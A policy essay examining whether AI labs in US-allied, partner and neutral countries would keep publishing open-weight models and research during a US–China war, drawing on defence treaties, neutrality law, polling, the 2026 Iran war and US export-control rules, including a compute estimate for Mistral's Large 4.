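# Whether AI labs outside the United States and China would keep publishing during a US–China war

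## What "keep publishing" means and which wars are in question

AI laboratories and universities in France, Britain, Canada, the Gulf states, Switzerland and elsewhere publish trained models and research papers on the open internet, where anyone in the United States or China can download them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit connection can download in under fifteen minutes. A lab cannot recall a model after posting it. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how copies multiply across mirror sites, torrents and peer-to-peer networks.

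In a war between the United States and China, both sides could use what AI labs publish. Labs outside the two countries might keep publishing, or they might join the United States in keeping their work secret. No such war has happened, so any answer is a judgement, and it depends on what a lab publishes, where it is and what kind of war is under way.

### What a lab publishes

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists three main components of a model: training data, weights, and the code that prepares the data and runs the training. Labs also publish research papers, often without releasing any of these components.

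Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download and run, whatever the licence says about commercial use. The downloader can run the model privately, paying only for hardware and electricity, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning also removes safeguards, with what Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe in *Beyond the Binary* as minimal cost and effort. Weights alone are not enough to repeat the training or work out fully why the model gives a particular answer. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, while others need specialised hardware, which a government at war would have.

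Training code shows how the developer built the model, and a reader with enough computing power can reuse it to build a different one. Training data lets outsiders trace what a model learned and from where. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of Olmo, a language model that the institute Ai2 released with its full dataset and snapshots from different stages of training. Researchers added new information to the data and watched the model memorise or forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Data can also matter for security. The Centre for Future Generations argues that in fields such as biosecurity, the specialised datasets needed to adapt a model for dangerous work are often harder to get than the model.

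A research paper describes a method that others can reuse. If a Swiss university published a way to train a model to the same standard with half the computation, readers could apply it on whatever chips they own to every model they build afterwards. They would still need chips, data and skilled people, so the paper would be most useful to a country that already trains large models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without training it, but newer models will soon overtake it. A military unit might put published weights to use that week, while a good paper could improve a rival's models for years. If so, a wartime rule that banned publishing weights but still allowed papers would miss much of what China, which has its own large developers, could use.

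### Between full publication and secrecy

A lab under pressure has several options short of silence, and some of them would let it go on describing itself as open.

A lab could post the weights under a restrictive licence, such as one that forbids military use, but this is a weak barrier. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models anyway. A French or Canadian court would have even less power over a Chinese army institute during a war, so a model under such a licence is, for practical purposes, still fully published.

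A lab could delay publication. OpenAI once postponed an open-weight model for more safety testing. A related practice is staged release, in which a lab gives selected users early access and publishes the model later. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral scheduled about three weeks of testing by developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights of its Large 4 model (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

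Three weeks is a short delay, but the length of a delay can matter more than whether the lab eventually publishes. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. A lab that held such a model for another six months would release it roughly a year behind the frontier. The lab would still be publishing, but much of the model's military value would probably be gone. Staged release also gives a government a chance to ask for more time before the second stage, and if that stage is repeatedly postponed, the lab has stopped publishing without announcing it.

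Under restricted release the weights stay private, and people use the model through a hosted service or as approved users. The operator of a hosted service can cut a user off, which isn't possible with open weights. The Centre for Future Generations describes two versions of restricted release for research. In one, only researchers with verified credentials may download a model, much as biomedical archives such as UK Biobank vet the people who use their records. In the other, researchers experiment with the model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and never handle the weights. In June 2026 the US government put two Anthropic models under export control and authorised their release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

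A lab can also publish a partial paper, one that reports a model's results without explaining how it was built, or that gives the theory without the code. Commercial labs do some of this in peacetime. Özcan and colleagues complain that developers often call a release open when they have shared only the weights.

Allied secrecy is the closest arrangement to full secrecy. Under it, governments friendly to the United States share AI results among themselves, withhold them from the public, and decide who can read a lab's work.

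Labs also mix these options by product. Meta has released some models while keeping its most advanced ones, and Mistral sells proprietary models alongside its open ones. The number of releases would therefore be a poor measure of wartime behaviour. A better measure would be whether and how a lab releases its most capable model, and how soon after completing it. A lab that kept releasing small models but held back its best would have largely stopped publishing what matters to the war. None of these choices would affect models already in circulation.

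### Third countries

A third country is any state other than the United States and China. Some are treaty allies, which have a defence treaty with the United States, as Britain, France and Canada do through NATO and Japan and South Korea do through bilateral agreements. Others are non-treaty partners, such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which cooperate with the United States on security without a mutual defence pledge. Neutrals, such as Switzerland, have a policy of staying out of other states' wars.

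These labels describe governments, and a country's AI sector may be aligned differently. The Centre for Future Generations points out that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A treaty ally may host a lab whose investors, chips and customers come mostly from abroad.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that matters to AI regulation but hosts no frontier developer. Its threshold for the frontier comes from California's law on frontier AI, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. France and Canada were the boundary cases. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but on estimates available at the end of July 2026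 neither had crossed the threshold. Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it suggests that third-country labs mostly publish good models rather than the very best, which limits what China would lose if they stopped.

### Three kinds of war

A crisis is a blockade or a short clash. Taiwan is the usual setting, but *Pathways to Protraction* (Greitens, 2025) notes that fighting could also begin around the Senkaku islands or in the South China Sea, where American treaties with Japan and the Philippines apply. In either place, an ally would be involved from the first day.

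A crisis would change most labs' legal obligations very little. Greitens cites polls in which 72 percent of Americans favoured sanctions on China in a conflict over Taiwan, but only 37 percent favoured using the navy to try to break a blockade. If Washington acted on those preferences, the first effect on a lab in Toronto or Abu Dhabi might be a new set of trade rules, or a call from a ministry asking it to hold its next model for a few weeks. Agreeing to such a short delay would do the lab little harm, so its consent would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a longer war.

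A regional war means months of US–China fighting around Taiwan, with few other countries taking part. Most other countries would be at peace while their main security partner or main chip supplier was at war. Several models would be due for release during the fighting, so governments and labs would need a policy on publishing, and just pausing releases would not be enough.

China's opening moves would strongly influence which allies fought. Greitens describes a conflict between Beijing's political and military interests. Leaving American allies alone might keep them out of the war, but striking first at US bases on their territory might remove forces that China would otherwise face. Her conversations with Japanese defence experts suggest that Japan's forces would be unlikely to join combat unless China attacked Japan itself. Defense News (2025) reported on a wargame study by the Center for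 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in which one scenario included attacks on American airbases in Japan and Guam. Such an attack could put a lab in Tokyo in a country at war overnight without changing the rules for a lab in Paris.

In a general war, American allies fight too, and the war is long. RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* sets out nine scenarios in which the two countries might have to sustain operations with no clear end date. An allied lab's government would be at war, probably with emergency powers and claims on the lab's staff and computers. Publishing a strong model would give the enemy access to it. Labs in countries that stayed out could still work under something like peacetime law, though probably under heavy pressure from both sides.

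One kind of war can turn into another. *Lights Out?* (Cancian and Heginbotham) draws on 26 CSIS wargames of a Chinese blockade and concludes that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are difficult to contain. Greitens thinks China might also fall back on a blockade after a failed landing. A lab deciding whether to publish model weights in the second week of a crisis cannot know whether the crisis will escalate. If it publishes them and the fighting spreads, the weights will stay available for the rest of the war.

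### The argument for allied secrecy

The case for expecting third-country labs to follow the United States into secrecy rests on four premises:

1. The lab's government sides with the United States.
2. Someone has legal power over the release, whether that is the lab's own government or the American one.
3. The lab's gains from publishing are smaller than its losses.
4. Withholding the work denies China something it lacks.

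If all four conditions hold, the lab would very probably stop publishing. But a lab might stop even where the government is neutral and no law forbids publication, if an American cloud provider threatened to drop it, large customers objected, or its researchers refused to help either army.

Conversely, a government might side firmly with Washington and have the power to block a release but decline to use it, perhaps because it regards an open national model as a strategic asset. That view has some American support. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned that foreign states could use published American models to strengthen their militaries, but also thought that available weights could improve cooperation with allies. Legal power can also come too late. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control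 once weights are public, so an order issued a day after release achieves little.

The premise that a ban would deny China something looks the weakest on present evidence, at least for general-purpose models. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, as Hedlin observes, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push users in other countries towards Chinese models. The first point should apply even more strongly to countries whose labs train smaller models than American labs do. But China could have better models overall and still lack a particular training method, a specialised dataset or a model unusually good at finding software flaws. A government weighing a ban would therefore have to check what each release contains before the lab posted it.

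## What alliances would require of America's partners

The argument that allied labs would stop publishing assumes that their governments would side with the United States. A government could do so by fighting China, cutting trade with China, or stopping labs from publishing unclassified research, and it could do any one of these without the others. America's main defence treaties create a qualified duty to help in some wars. They contain almost nothing about trade with an enemy, and nothing that would require a lab in Paris or Toronto to withhold an unclassified model.

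### Where NATO's duty to help stops

Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* commits Canada, Britain, France and the other members to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then assist the country under attack with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. Because each government chooses its own response, one might send troops and another fuel and medical supplies, and both could argue they had met their obligation.

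Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty defines where an attack counts under Article 5. It covers attacks on members' territory in Europe and North America, on Turkey, and on islands under members' jurisdiction in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also covers attacks on members' forces, ships and aircraft in that area or in the Mediterranean.

A war over Taiwan would begin far outside the area that NATO's Article 5 covers. Taiwan is not a NATO member, so an invasion of the island would create no duty under Article 5. A Chinese missile strike on Guam would not create one either, because Guam, though American territory with large American bases, is in the western Pacific. An attack that sank an American destroyer would create a duty if it happened in the Mediterranean, but not in the Taiwan Strait.

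Hawaii probably falls outside too, though its case is less clear. It sits in the middle of the Pacific, and the clause on islands covers only the North Atlantic. A lawyer could still argue that Hawaii is part of North America because it has been an American state since 1959.

A regional war could therefore go on for months, with heavy American losses, without obliging any European ally to help. A strike on California or Alaska would create that obligation, and such a strike is most likely in a general war. Even then, each ally would choose its own contribution. A government that wanted to be seen helping without sending ships might find that asking a lab to withhold a model was one of its easier options.

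Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty has no geographical limit. Members must consult whenever any of them thinks a member's security is threatened. Washington could call such a meeting in the first hours of a blockade and use it to ask for export restrictions or a pause in publishing. The allies would have to discuss the request but would be free to refuse it.

### The Pacific treaties, the EU and the Gulf

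The defense clause of the 1960 US–Japan security treaty covers an armed attack on either country in territory Japan administers. Japan has no treaty duty to defend Guam or Taiwan, but a missile attack on an American base in Okinawa would trigger the clause immediately. The treaty also lets American forces use bases in Japan for the security of the Far East, so the Japanese government would face hard decisions about those bases even if nobody attacked Japan.

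South Korea's 1953 treaty is broader than Japan's. It covers attacks in the Pacific area on territory that either country administers, which on a plain reading includes Guam and Hawaii. Australia's 1951 treaty with the United States and New Zealand (ANZUS) is broader still, because it also covers armed forces, ships and aircraft in the Pacific. The table shows whether, on a plain reading, a Chinese attack on each target would trigger a partner's duty to respond.

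| Treaty | Taiwan | Guam | Hawaii | US warship in the Taiwan Strait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | No | No | Probably not | No |
| US–Japan | No | No | No | No |
| US–South Korea | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ANZUS | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three Pacific treaties require each country to act to meet the common danger in line with its constitutional processes. This gives South Korea and Australia about as much discretion over how to respond as Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty gives France.

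The European Union's defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, is worded more strongly than NATO's. If a member suffers armed aggression on its territory, the others owe it aid and assistance by all the means in their power. But the United States is not a member, so attacks on American forces do not trigger the clause. The clause also accommodates the policies of neutral members such as Austria and Ireland.

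Australia, Britain and the United States set up AUKUS in 2021 to cooperate on building nuclear-powered submarines and developing military technology, including AI. It has no mutual defence clause. A British lab would have obligations under AUKUS only if it worked on one of its projects, in which case it would have to protect what the partners shared with it.

Most other Gulf states, like the United Arab Emirates, have no mutual defence treaty with the United States, only agreements that deal mainly with bases, arms sales and training. The lack of a treaty did not prevent military help in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Middle East Eye reported that American forces had gained access to King Fahd Air Base in western Saudi Arabia. Spain, a NATO ally, refused them the use of two bases in the same war. So a treaty is not a very good predictor of which governments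 will help.

### Trade with China

None of these treaties obliges an ally to stop trading with America's enemy. The closest provision in the North Atlantic Treaty is Article 2, under which members seek to avoid conflict in their economic policies and encourage economic collaboration with one another. It concerns dealings among the members and would be very hard to read as requiring an embargo on China. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their technology embargo through a separate, informal committee.

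European governments restrict trade with China, but for their own reasons. *Trust the numbers*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that EU leaders backed stronger trade defences in June 2026, including "Buy European" provisions and limits on high-risk Chinese technology. France, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Spain had pressed for tougher action, while Germany at first declined to join them. Spain pushed for this harder line on Chinese trade in the same year that it refused to help the United States militarily.

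European support for tougher trade policy is only weak evidence of support for secrecy in AI. These trade measures mostly limit what China can sell in Europe, and a government worried about jobs in its car industry has no particular reason to want to keep European model weights from China as well.

### What allies have promised to keep secret

NATO members have an agreement about keeping inventions secret. Fourteen governments signed the *Agreement for the Mutual Safeguarding of Secrecy of Inventions Relating to Defence* in Paris in September 1960. It is still in use, and Finland, which joined NATO in 2023, published it in its treaty series in 2024.

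The agreement deals with a narrow problem. When a government orders secrecy on a defence invention, it usually also forbids the inventor to apply for a patent abroad, because a foreign patent office might publish the application. The inventor then loses protection in every other country. Under the agreement, the first government can allow an application in another member state, which must keep the invention secret until the first government asks it to stop. The second state may require the applicant to give up any claim to compensation for losses that the secrecy causes.

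No obligation arises until an inventor has applied for a patent and the government that receives the application has ordered secrecy in the interests of national defence. That government must then permit an application in a second country, and either it or the inventor must ask the second country to protect the secret.

Publishing a paper or a set of weights involves none of these steps. If a French lab trains a model and posts it, there is no secret patent application for another member to protect. The United States also could not use the agreement to classify the model on France's behalf, because the duty follows from a secrecy order by the government that first received the patent application. The agreement might matter if an American company filed a secret patent application for a training method and, with permission, filed it in France too, because the French government would have to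 protect that filing. The agreement has no rule for a French researcher who independently discovers the same method and publishes it.

A separate *NATO Agreement on the Communication of Technical Information for Defence Purposes* covers technical information that member governments share to strengthen their defences. The Five Eyes arrangement, which grew out of a 1946 British–American signals intelligence agreement and now includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, protects the intelligence its members share. Both would bind a lab that received such material, but they give Washington no say over a model that a Canadian company trained on public data with its own staff.

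Allied secrecy in AI would therefore need a new agreement, or separate national decisions that happened to match. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched one possible basis, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together at sites with extensive security controls. Allies would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield proposed starting with a pilot and scaling up gradually, and thought that building such institutions might take years or decades. War could speed that up a great deal, but labs would still be releasing models while governments negotiated.

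### What neutrality law allows

A country that stays out of the war also has duties, set out mainly in the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907). Under Article 7, a neutral state need not stop the export, to either side, of arms or of "anything which can be of use to an army". Under Article 8, it need not restrict either side's use of telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether public or private. Under Article 9, a state that does restrict any of these things must apply the restriction impartially to both sides.

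If a company in Zurich posts a model's weights for anyone to download, Switzerland has no duty to stop it. Weights can be useful to an army, but Article 7 does not require a neutral state to block private exports, and both armies can download the same file. A public university is a slightly harder case, because the law is stricter about what a neutral state supplies than about what its citizens sell. Publishing a model to the whole world probably does not amount to supplying an army, though the law dates from 1907 and was not written with this question in mind.

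Suppose the company sells a hosted service to American forces and turns Chinese customers away. If the service counts as a supply, Switzerland need not intervene, and the company keeps its neutral status under Article 18, which allows neutral persons to supply one side. If it counts as a communications network, turning Chinese customers away is a problem under Article 9, which requires a neutral state to ensure that private owners of cables and wireless equipment are as impartial as the state itself. Supply seems the closer fit because the customer is paying for the model's answers, and the network only carries them. But a company that helped one army choose targets might be committing acts in favour of a belligerent under Article 17, and would then lose its protection as a neutral.

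A third possibility is that the company withholds its weights because Washington asked. If the company decides this for itself, the state has restricted nothing and Article 9 does not apply. The Swiss government could also order it to withhold the weights from everyone, because that rule formally treats both sides equally, even if an American request prompted it and China may lose more by it. But if American agencies then receive a private copy, Switzerland would be restricting one side while supplying the other, and would no longer be impartial.

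It is uncertain how much this law would restrain anyone. Under Article 20, the convention applies only if every country fighting is a party to it, and Britain signed but never ratified it. If Britain were fighting, neutrals would have to rely on customary law, which most lawyers think contains much the same rules. Many states that stay out of a war also don't behave as strict neutrals. European governments armed Ukraine without regarding themselves as parties to the war, and France could favour the United States in the same way in a war over Taiwan.

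Switzerland takes the rules more seriously, and in 2026 it applied them to the United States. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026), the government would authorise no exports of war materiel to the countries involved while the war lasted, and a group of experts would regularly review existing licences and exports of other goods. Swissinfo's *Swiss Ban Arms Exports to US During Iran War Over Neutrality* reports that the review covered dual-use goods, but existing American licences remained valid because the government judged them irrelevant to the war. The government also approved three American requests to fly over Switzerland, for a maintenance flight and two transport aircraft, and refused two others, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland refuses two US requests for flyovers linked to Iran war*. It judged requests case by case, according to their connection with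 the fighting. Swiss officials could treat AI models the same way, blocking a military contract while allowing general publication.

### What Europeans and Australians told pollsters

Where treaties leave the choice to governments, public opinion affects what they choose. The most direct European evidence is an ECFR poll from April 2023 of 16,168 people in 11 EU countries. Half the respondents said what position their own country should take if the United States and China came into conflict over Taiwan, and half said what position Europe should take. Overall, 62 percent favored staying neutral and 23 percent favored taking America's side, according to Bermingham in the *South China Morning Post*. *Keeping America close, Russia down, and China far away* (Puglierin and Zerka, 2023) reports that support for the United States was highest in Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Denmark, but even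 in Sweden 49 percent chose neutrality.

The 2023 poll was taken when transatlantic relations were good. About 30 percent of respondents saw the United States as an ally, and they were much more willing than others to take its side over Taiwan. *Home alone* (Kobzová and Zerka 2026) reports that by May 2026 only 11 percent saw it as an ally and 25 percent called it a rival or an adversary, based on a survey of 19,481 people in 15 countries. That survey included Britain and Switzerland, which the 2023 poll did not, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, support for joining the American side over Taiwan has probably fallen since 2023. It could recover, since most respondents in 2026 expected relations to improve once Donald Trump leaves office.

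Another survey, which covered nine EU countries and was published by a French magazine in December 2025, had similar results. Fifty-five percent of respondents wanted to keep the same distance from the United States and China, while a fifth preferred to align with the United States and 4 percent with China (The Star, *Most Europeans want to keep same distance between US and China*, 2025). The question was about alignment in general and did not mention a war.

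Australians gave very different answers. The Lowy Institute's *Australia's response to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2026) found that 60 percent would support sending the navy, alongside the United States, to help prevent a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sanctions on China had 69 percent support, down from 76 percent in 2023, and arms for Taiwan had 61 percent. Australia's Pacific location and Pacific treaty explain some of the gap, and the wording of the questions probably explains some too. Lowy asked people whether they would support or oppose particular actions if China invaded, while ECFR offered neutrality as an answer, which sounds attractive to people who have not been told its consequences.

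Sanctions also have more support among Europeans than a war does. In the 2023 ECFR poll, 41 percent were ready to sanction China if it sent weapons to Russia, even at serious cost to Western economies, and 33 percent were opposed. None of these pollsters asked about AI research. A request to withhold a model would not noticeably affect most voters, so their reluctance to fight may be a poor guide to whether they would object to it.

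European leaders have mostly avoided commitments. In April 2023 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Europe should follow neither the American nor the Chinese position on Taiwan, which drew a strong international backlash, according to The Japan Times (2023). Britain, France and Germany have since issued a joint statement of concern about Chinese activities off Taiwan, which commits them to nothing (The Jerusalem Post, *UK, France, Germany concerned about Chinese activities off coast of Taiwan*). Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, warns that Europe would have only hours to respond to an escalation and is not set up to move that fast. If so, a lab with a release scheduled for the first week of a crisis might well have to decide whether to go ahead without instructions from its government.

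### How Europe responded to the Iran war

In 2026 the United States asked European allies to help it in a war outside the NATO area. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, with little or no warning to allies. Trump then asked several countries to send warships to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply passes.

A spokesman for the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the Iran war was "not NATO's war", because NATO exists to defend the alliance area, and complained that Washington had not consulted Berlin beforehand. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, promised to consider a request carefully if it came through NATO. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would not be drawn into the wider war, though he was discussing the use of mine-hunting drones. Few European allies openly opposed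 the war at that stage (McNeil and Cook, 2026, *The Iran war 'is not NATO's war'*).

Refusals became firmer as the month went on. Spain barred American forces from using the Rota and Morón bases and later closed its airspace to their aircraft. Italy denied American planes permission to land at a base in Sicily. France refused passage to an aircraft carrying ammunition to Israel, even after Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised the matter in person, according to Axios' *Trump attacks allies, signals Iran war may end without opening Hormuz* (2026).

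But the same governments helped in other ways. Britain and France helped Gulf states intercept Iranian drones and missiles. Starmer at first kept American bombers out of British bases, then let them use RAF Fairford and Diego Garcia for what he called defensive missions against Iranian missile launchers, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told the Senate that most European allies had been "extremely supportive". AviationPros' *Europe Hardens Stance Against Trump's Iran War in Threat to NATO* (2026) reports that the offensive relied heavily on European bases, ports and airspace.

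Refusing did not bring immediate punishment either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump had threatened to cut trade with Spain over the bases, but by 1 April he had imposed no tariffs, according to The National (2026). That could partly reassure a government weighing an American request to restrict its labs. However, Spain belongs to a customs union of 27 countries, which makes it harder to single out than Canada or the United Arab Emirates.

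The United States started the Iran war without consulting its allies. If China attacked Taiwan, many Europeans would see China as the aggressor, and a government that had refused to help bomb Iran might be much readier to help. But China could retaliate against European trade on a scale that Iran could not, which might make governments more reluctant.

The requests in 2026 also concerned bases, airspace and warships, all of which would have tied the ally directly to the bombing. Asking a lab to postpone a release is a much smaller favour, which a government can grant without a parliamentary vote or public announcement. Britain's change of position on its airbases is perhaps the most useful precedent. A government that refuses to join a war may still agree, within weeks, to a limited request that it can describe as defensive. Keeping a model with strong hacking abilities off the internet would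 be easy to describe that way.

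## How far American and Chinese export law reaches foreign labs

If American law applied directly to a lab in Paris or Toronto, Washington could restrict what the lab publishes without French or Canadian help. US export rules follow some goods and technology around the world, and most large models trained outside China depend on American-designed chips. But the rules exclude software that is already public, including open weights, so Washington would have to rewrite them before it could control a foreign open release. For now, it has mostly practical power over foreign labs, through chips, cloud services and websites.

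### From a Paris data centre to American jurisdiction

Suppose a French lab trains a model on Nvidia chips in France and plans to post the weights online. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, can require a licence only if the weights are "subject to" its regulations. The regulations cover items in the United States, American-origin items anywhere, foreign items with enough controlled American content, and some foreign items made with American technology, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on its type, where it is going and who will use it.

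Weights created in France are not of American origin, but a private copy the lab kept on a server in Virginia would be an item in the United States, and sending it abroad would be an export. The model is unlikely to be controlled under the test for American content. For software going to China, the usual threshold is 25 percent of the product's value, and only controlled American software inside the product counts. The chips used to train the model therefore don't count. An American open-weight model used as a starting point wouldn't count either, because published software is not controlled.

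Publishing the model would in any case remove it from American jurisdiction under the exclusion for published material. This exclusion covers unclassified software and technology available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting a file on a public website is enough to qualify. The narrow exceptions are some encryption software and files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun.

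Franzen reported that Mistral expected to release Large 4 under a custom licence, whose terms could affect whether the weights count as published. They probably would if the licence only limited commercial use, since anyone could pass them on, but they might not if it forbade redistribution.

The exclusion also starts only when the weights become public, so it does not cover the first stage of a staged release. Before publication, universities have some extra protection from a separate exclusion for fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, provided they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university that agreed to hold back a model at Washington's request could lose that protection. Under American law, a foreign lab is safest if it publishes quickly and completely, but Washington would want the opposite in a war.

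The United States usually controls foreign-made items through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security has written about a dozen versions for particular products, countries and companies. A foreign item comes under American jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology. When the rule is applied to AI, the data centre is the plant, the chips are its essential equipment and the model weights are the product.

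None of these versions covers a published model, because the regulations exclude published material even when it is a foreign direct product. Private weights are more likely to be covered. One version applies to Huawei and certain other Chinese companies on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. It covers almost any foreign item made with equipment derived from specified American technology, if one of those companies is a party to the deal. On a broad reading, a French lab would need an American licence to sell private weights to Huawei, but not to post the same weights publicly for Huawei to download.

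BIS can also notify a specific person or company, first orally and then in writing, that a foreign-made item falls under a foreign direct product rule and needs a licence. The notice must be based on one of those rules, so it could not easily override the published exclusion. It would be most useful to BIS shortly before a release, while the weights were still private and the lab had little time to get legal advice.

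The deemed-export rule adds little to the reach of American export law. It treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and a matching rule covers disclosures abroad to nationals of a third country. Both apply only to technology already subject to American rules. They could restrict what an American partner shares with a French lab, or what the lab's California office shows its foreign staff, but would not cover a model the lab built independently in France.

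Rules on American citizens differ because they apply wherever the person lives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) barred Americans from supporting certain foreign military-intelligence work, including China's, without a licence. According to PocketLaw's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, support includes sending an item from one foreign country to another, even when American rules don't cover the item itself.

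An American engineer in London who sent a model to a Chinese military-intelligence unit would clearly need a licence. Uploading the model for anyone to download would be much harder to prosecute, because the rule applies only if the engineer knows that a prohibited user will receive it. In a war, the US government could warn American staff that it would presume they knew this. Many would probably then refuse to take part in a release, but the lab could give the work to someone else.

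### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States has come close to regulating foreign-trained weights once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule, which created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), sending such weights to any country would require a licence, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

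The Diffusion rule had its own foreign direct product rule. If a lab outside the United States trained a closed model above the threshold on controlled American chips, the lab needed an American licence to send the model's weights anywhere in the world. The rule also covered fine-tuned or compressed models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave allies easier terms through a licence exception for eligible transfers to companies based in 18 listed places, including France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The list excluded Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It was a peacetime list based partly on how well each government prevented diversion, so it may be a better guide than the treaties to whom Washington would trust with AI in a war.

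BIS required no licence for open weights, which it said was consistent with its general practice, and it imposed no new limits on access through apps or programming interfaces. A lab in Paris could therefore have trained a model far above the threshold and posted the weights for everyone, including users in China, but it would have needed a licence to send the same weights privately to a customer in Dubai. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the exemption to the difficulty of containing weights after publication.

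The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. But the foreign direct product rule for model weights still appeared in the regulations in August 2026. *Open and controlled* (2026), an analysis by the French open-source consultancy inno3, argues that a simple policy statement could bring the Diffusion rule back into use. That would also restore the exemption for open weights.

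### How close Mistral Large 4 came to the threshold

Mistral's largest model, Large 4, helps show which labs a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover. Franzen reported that the company trained it from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. The number of operations used in training is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice (the utilisation) and the training time in seconds.

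A reasonable figure for peak speed is 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia advertises 360 × 10^15 for a rack of 72 such GPUs doing 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10^15 each. That figure assumes a shortcut in which the chip skips half the numbers, and training runs rarely use it, so the practical peak is half as high. With 40 percent utilisation over 60 days:

4,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

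That is about a fifth of the threshold, but the estimate depends on its assumptions. Many labs do part of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed. And a Grace Blackwell unit contains two GPUs, so if Mistral's figure counted units rather than GPUs, the run used 8,000 GPUs.

| Assumptions | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPUs, 16-bit, 30% utilisation, 60 days | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16% |
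| 4,000 GPUs, 16-bit, 40%, 60 days | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| 4,000 GPUs, 16-bit, 40%, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 31% |
| 4,000 GPUs, 8-bit, 40%, 60 days | 4.1 × 10^25 | 41% |
| 8,000 GPUs, 8-bit, 40%, 60 days | 8.3 × 10^25 | 83% |

The model's size provides a rough check on these estimates. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, and Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. The central estimate therefore implies about 70 trillion tokens, roughly twice what Alibaba reported for Qwen3. The highest implies about 280 trillion, which is hard to believe. Mistral's actual training compute was probably near the central estimate or below it.

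Mistral's Large 4 would have fallen outside the Diffusion rule even if BIS had been enforcing it and open weights had not been exempt. With the same chips and utilisation, Mistral would need to train for more than nine months, or use about 19,000 GPUs for two months, to reach the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations.

That margin may not last. Mistral trained its previous large model on 3,000 older H200 GPUs, and the newer cluster has a little over three times their combined peak speed. Another increase of that size would bring a two-month run to about 7 × 10^25 operations, and one more after that would take it well past the threshold.

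### What Washington would have to rewrite

To control foreign open releases, BIS would first have to make model weights an exception to the exclusion for published material, as it did for gun-making files in 2020. It would also need a classification that included open weights, with a threshold closer to 10^25 if it wanted to cover models like Large 4. Finally, it would need a foreign direct product rule tied to that classification, and much of that rule is already written.

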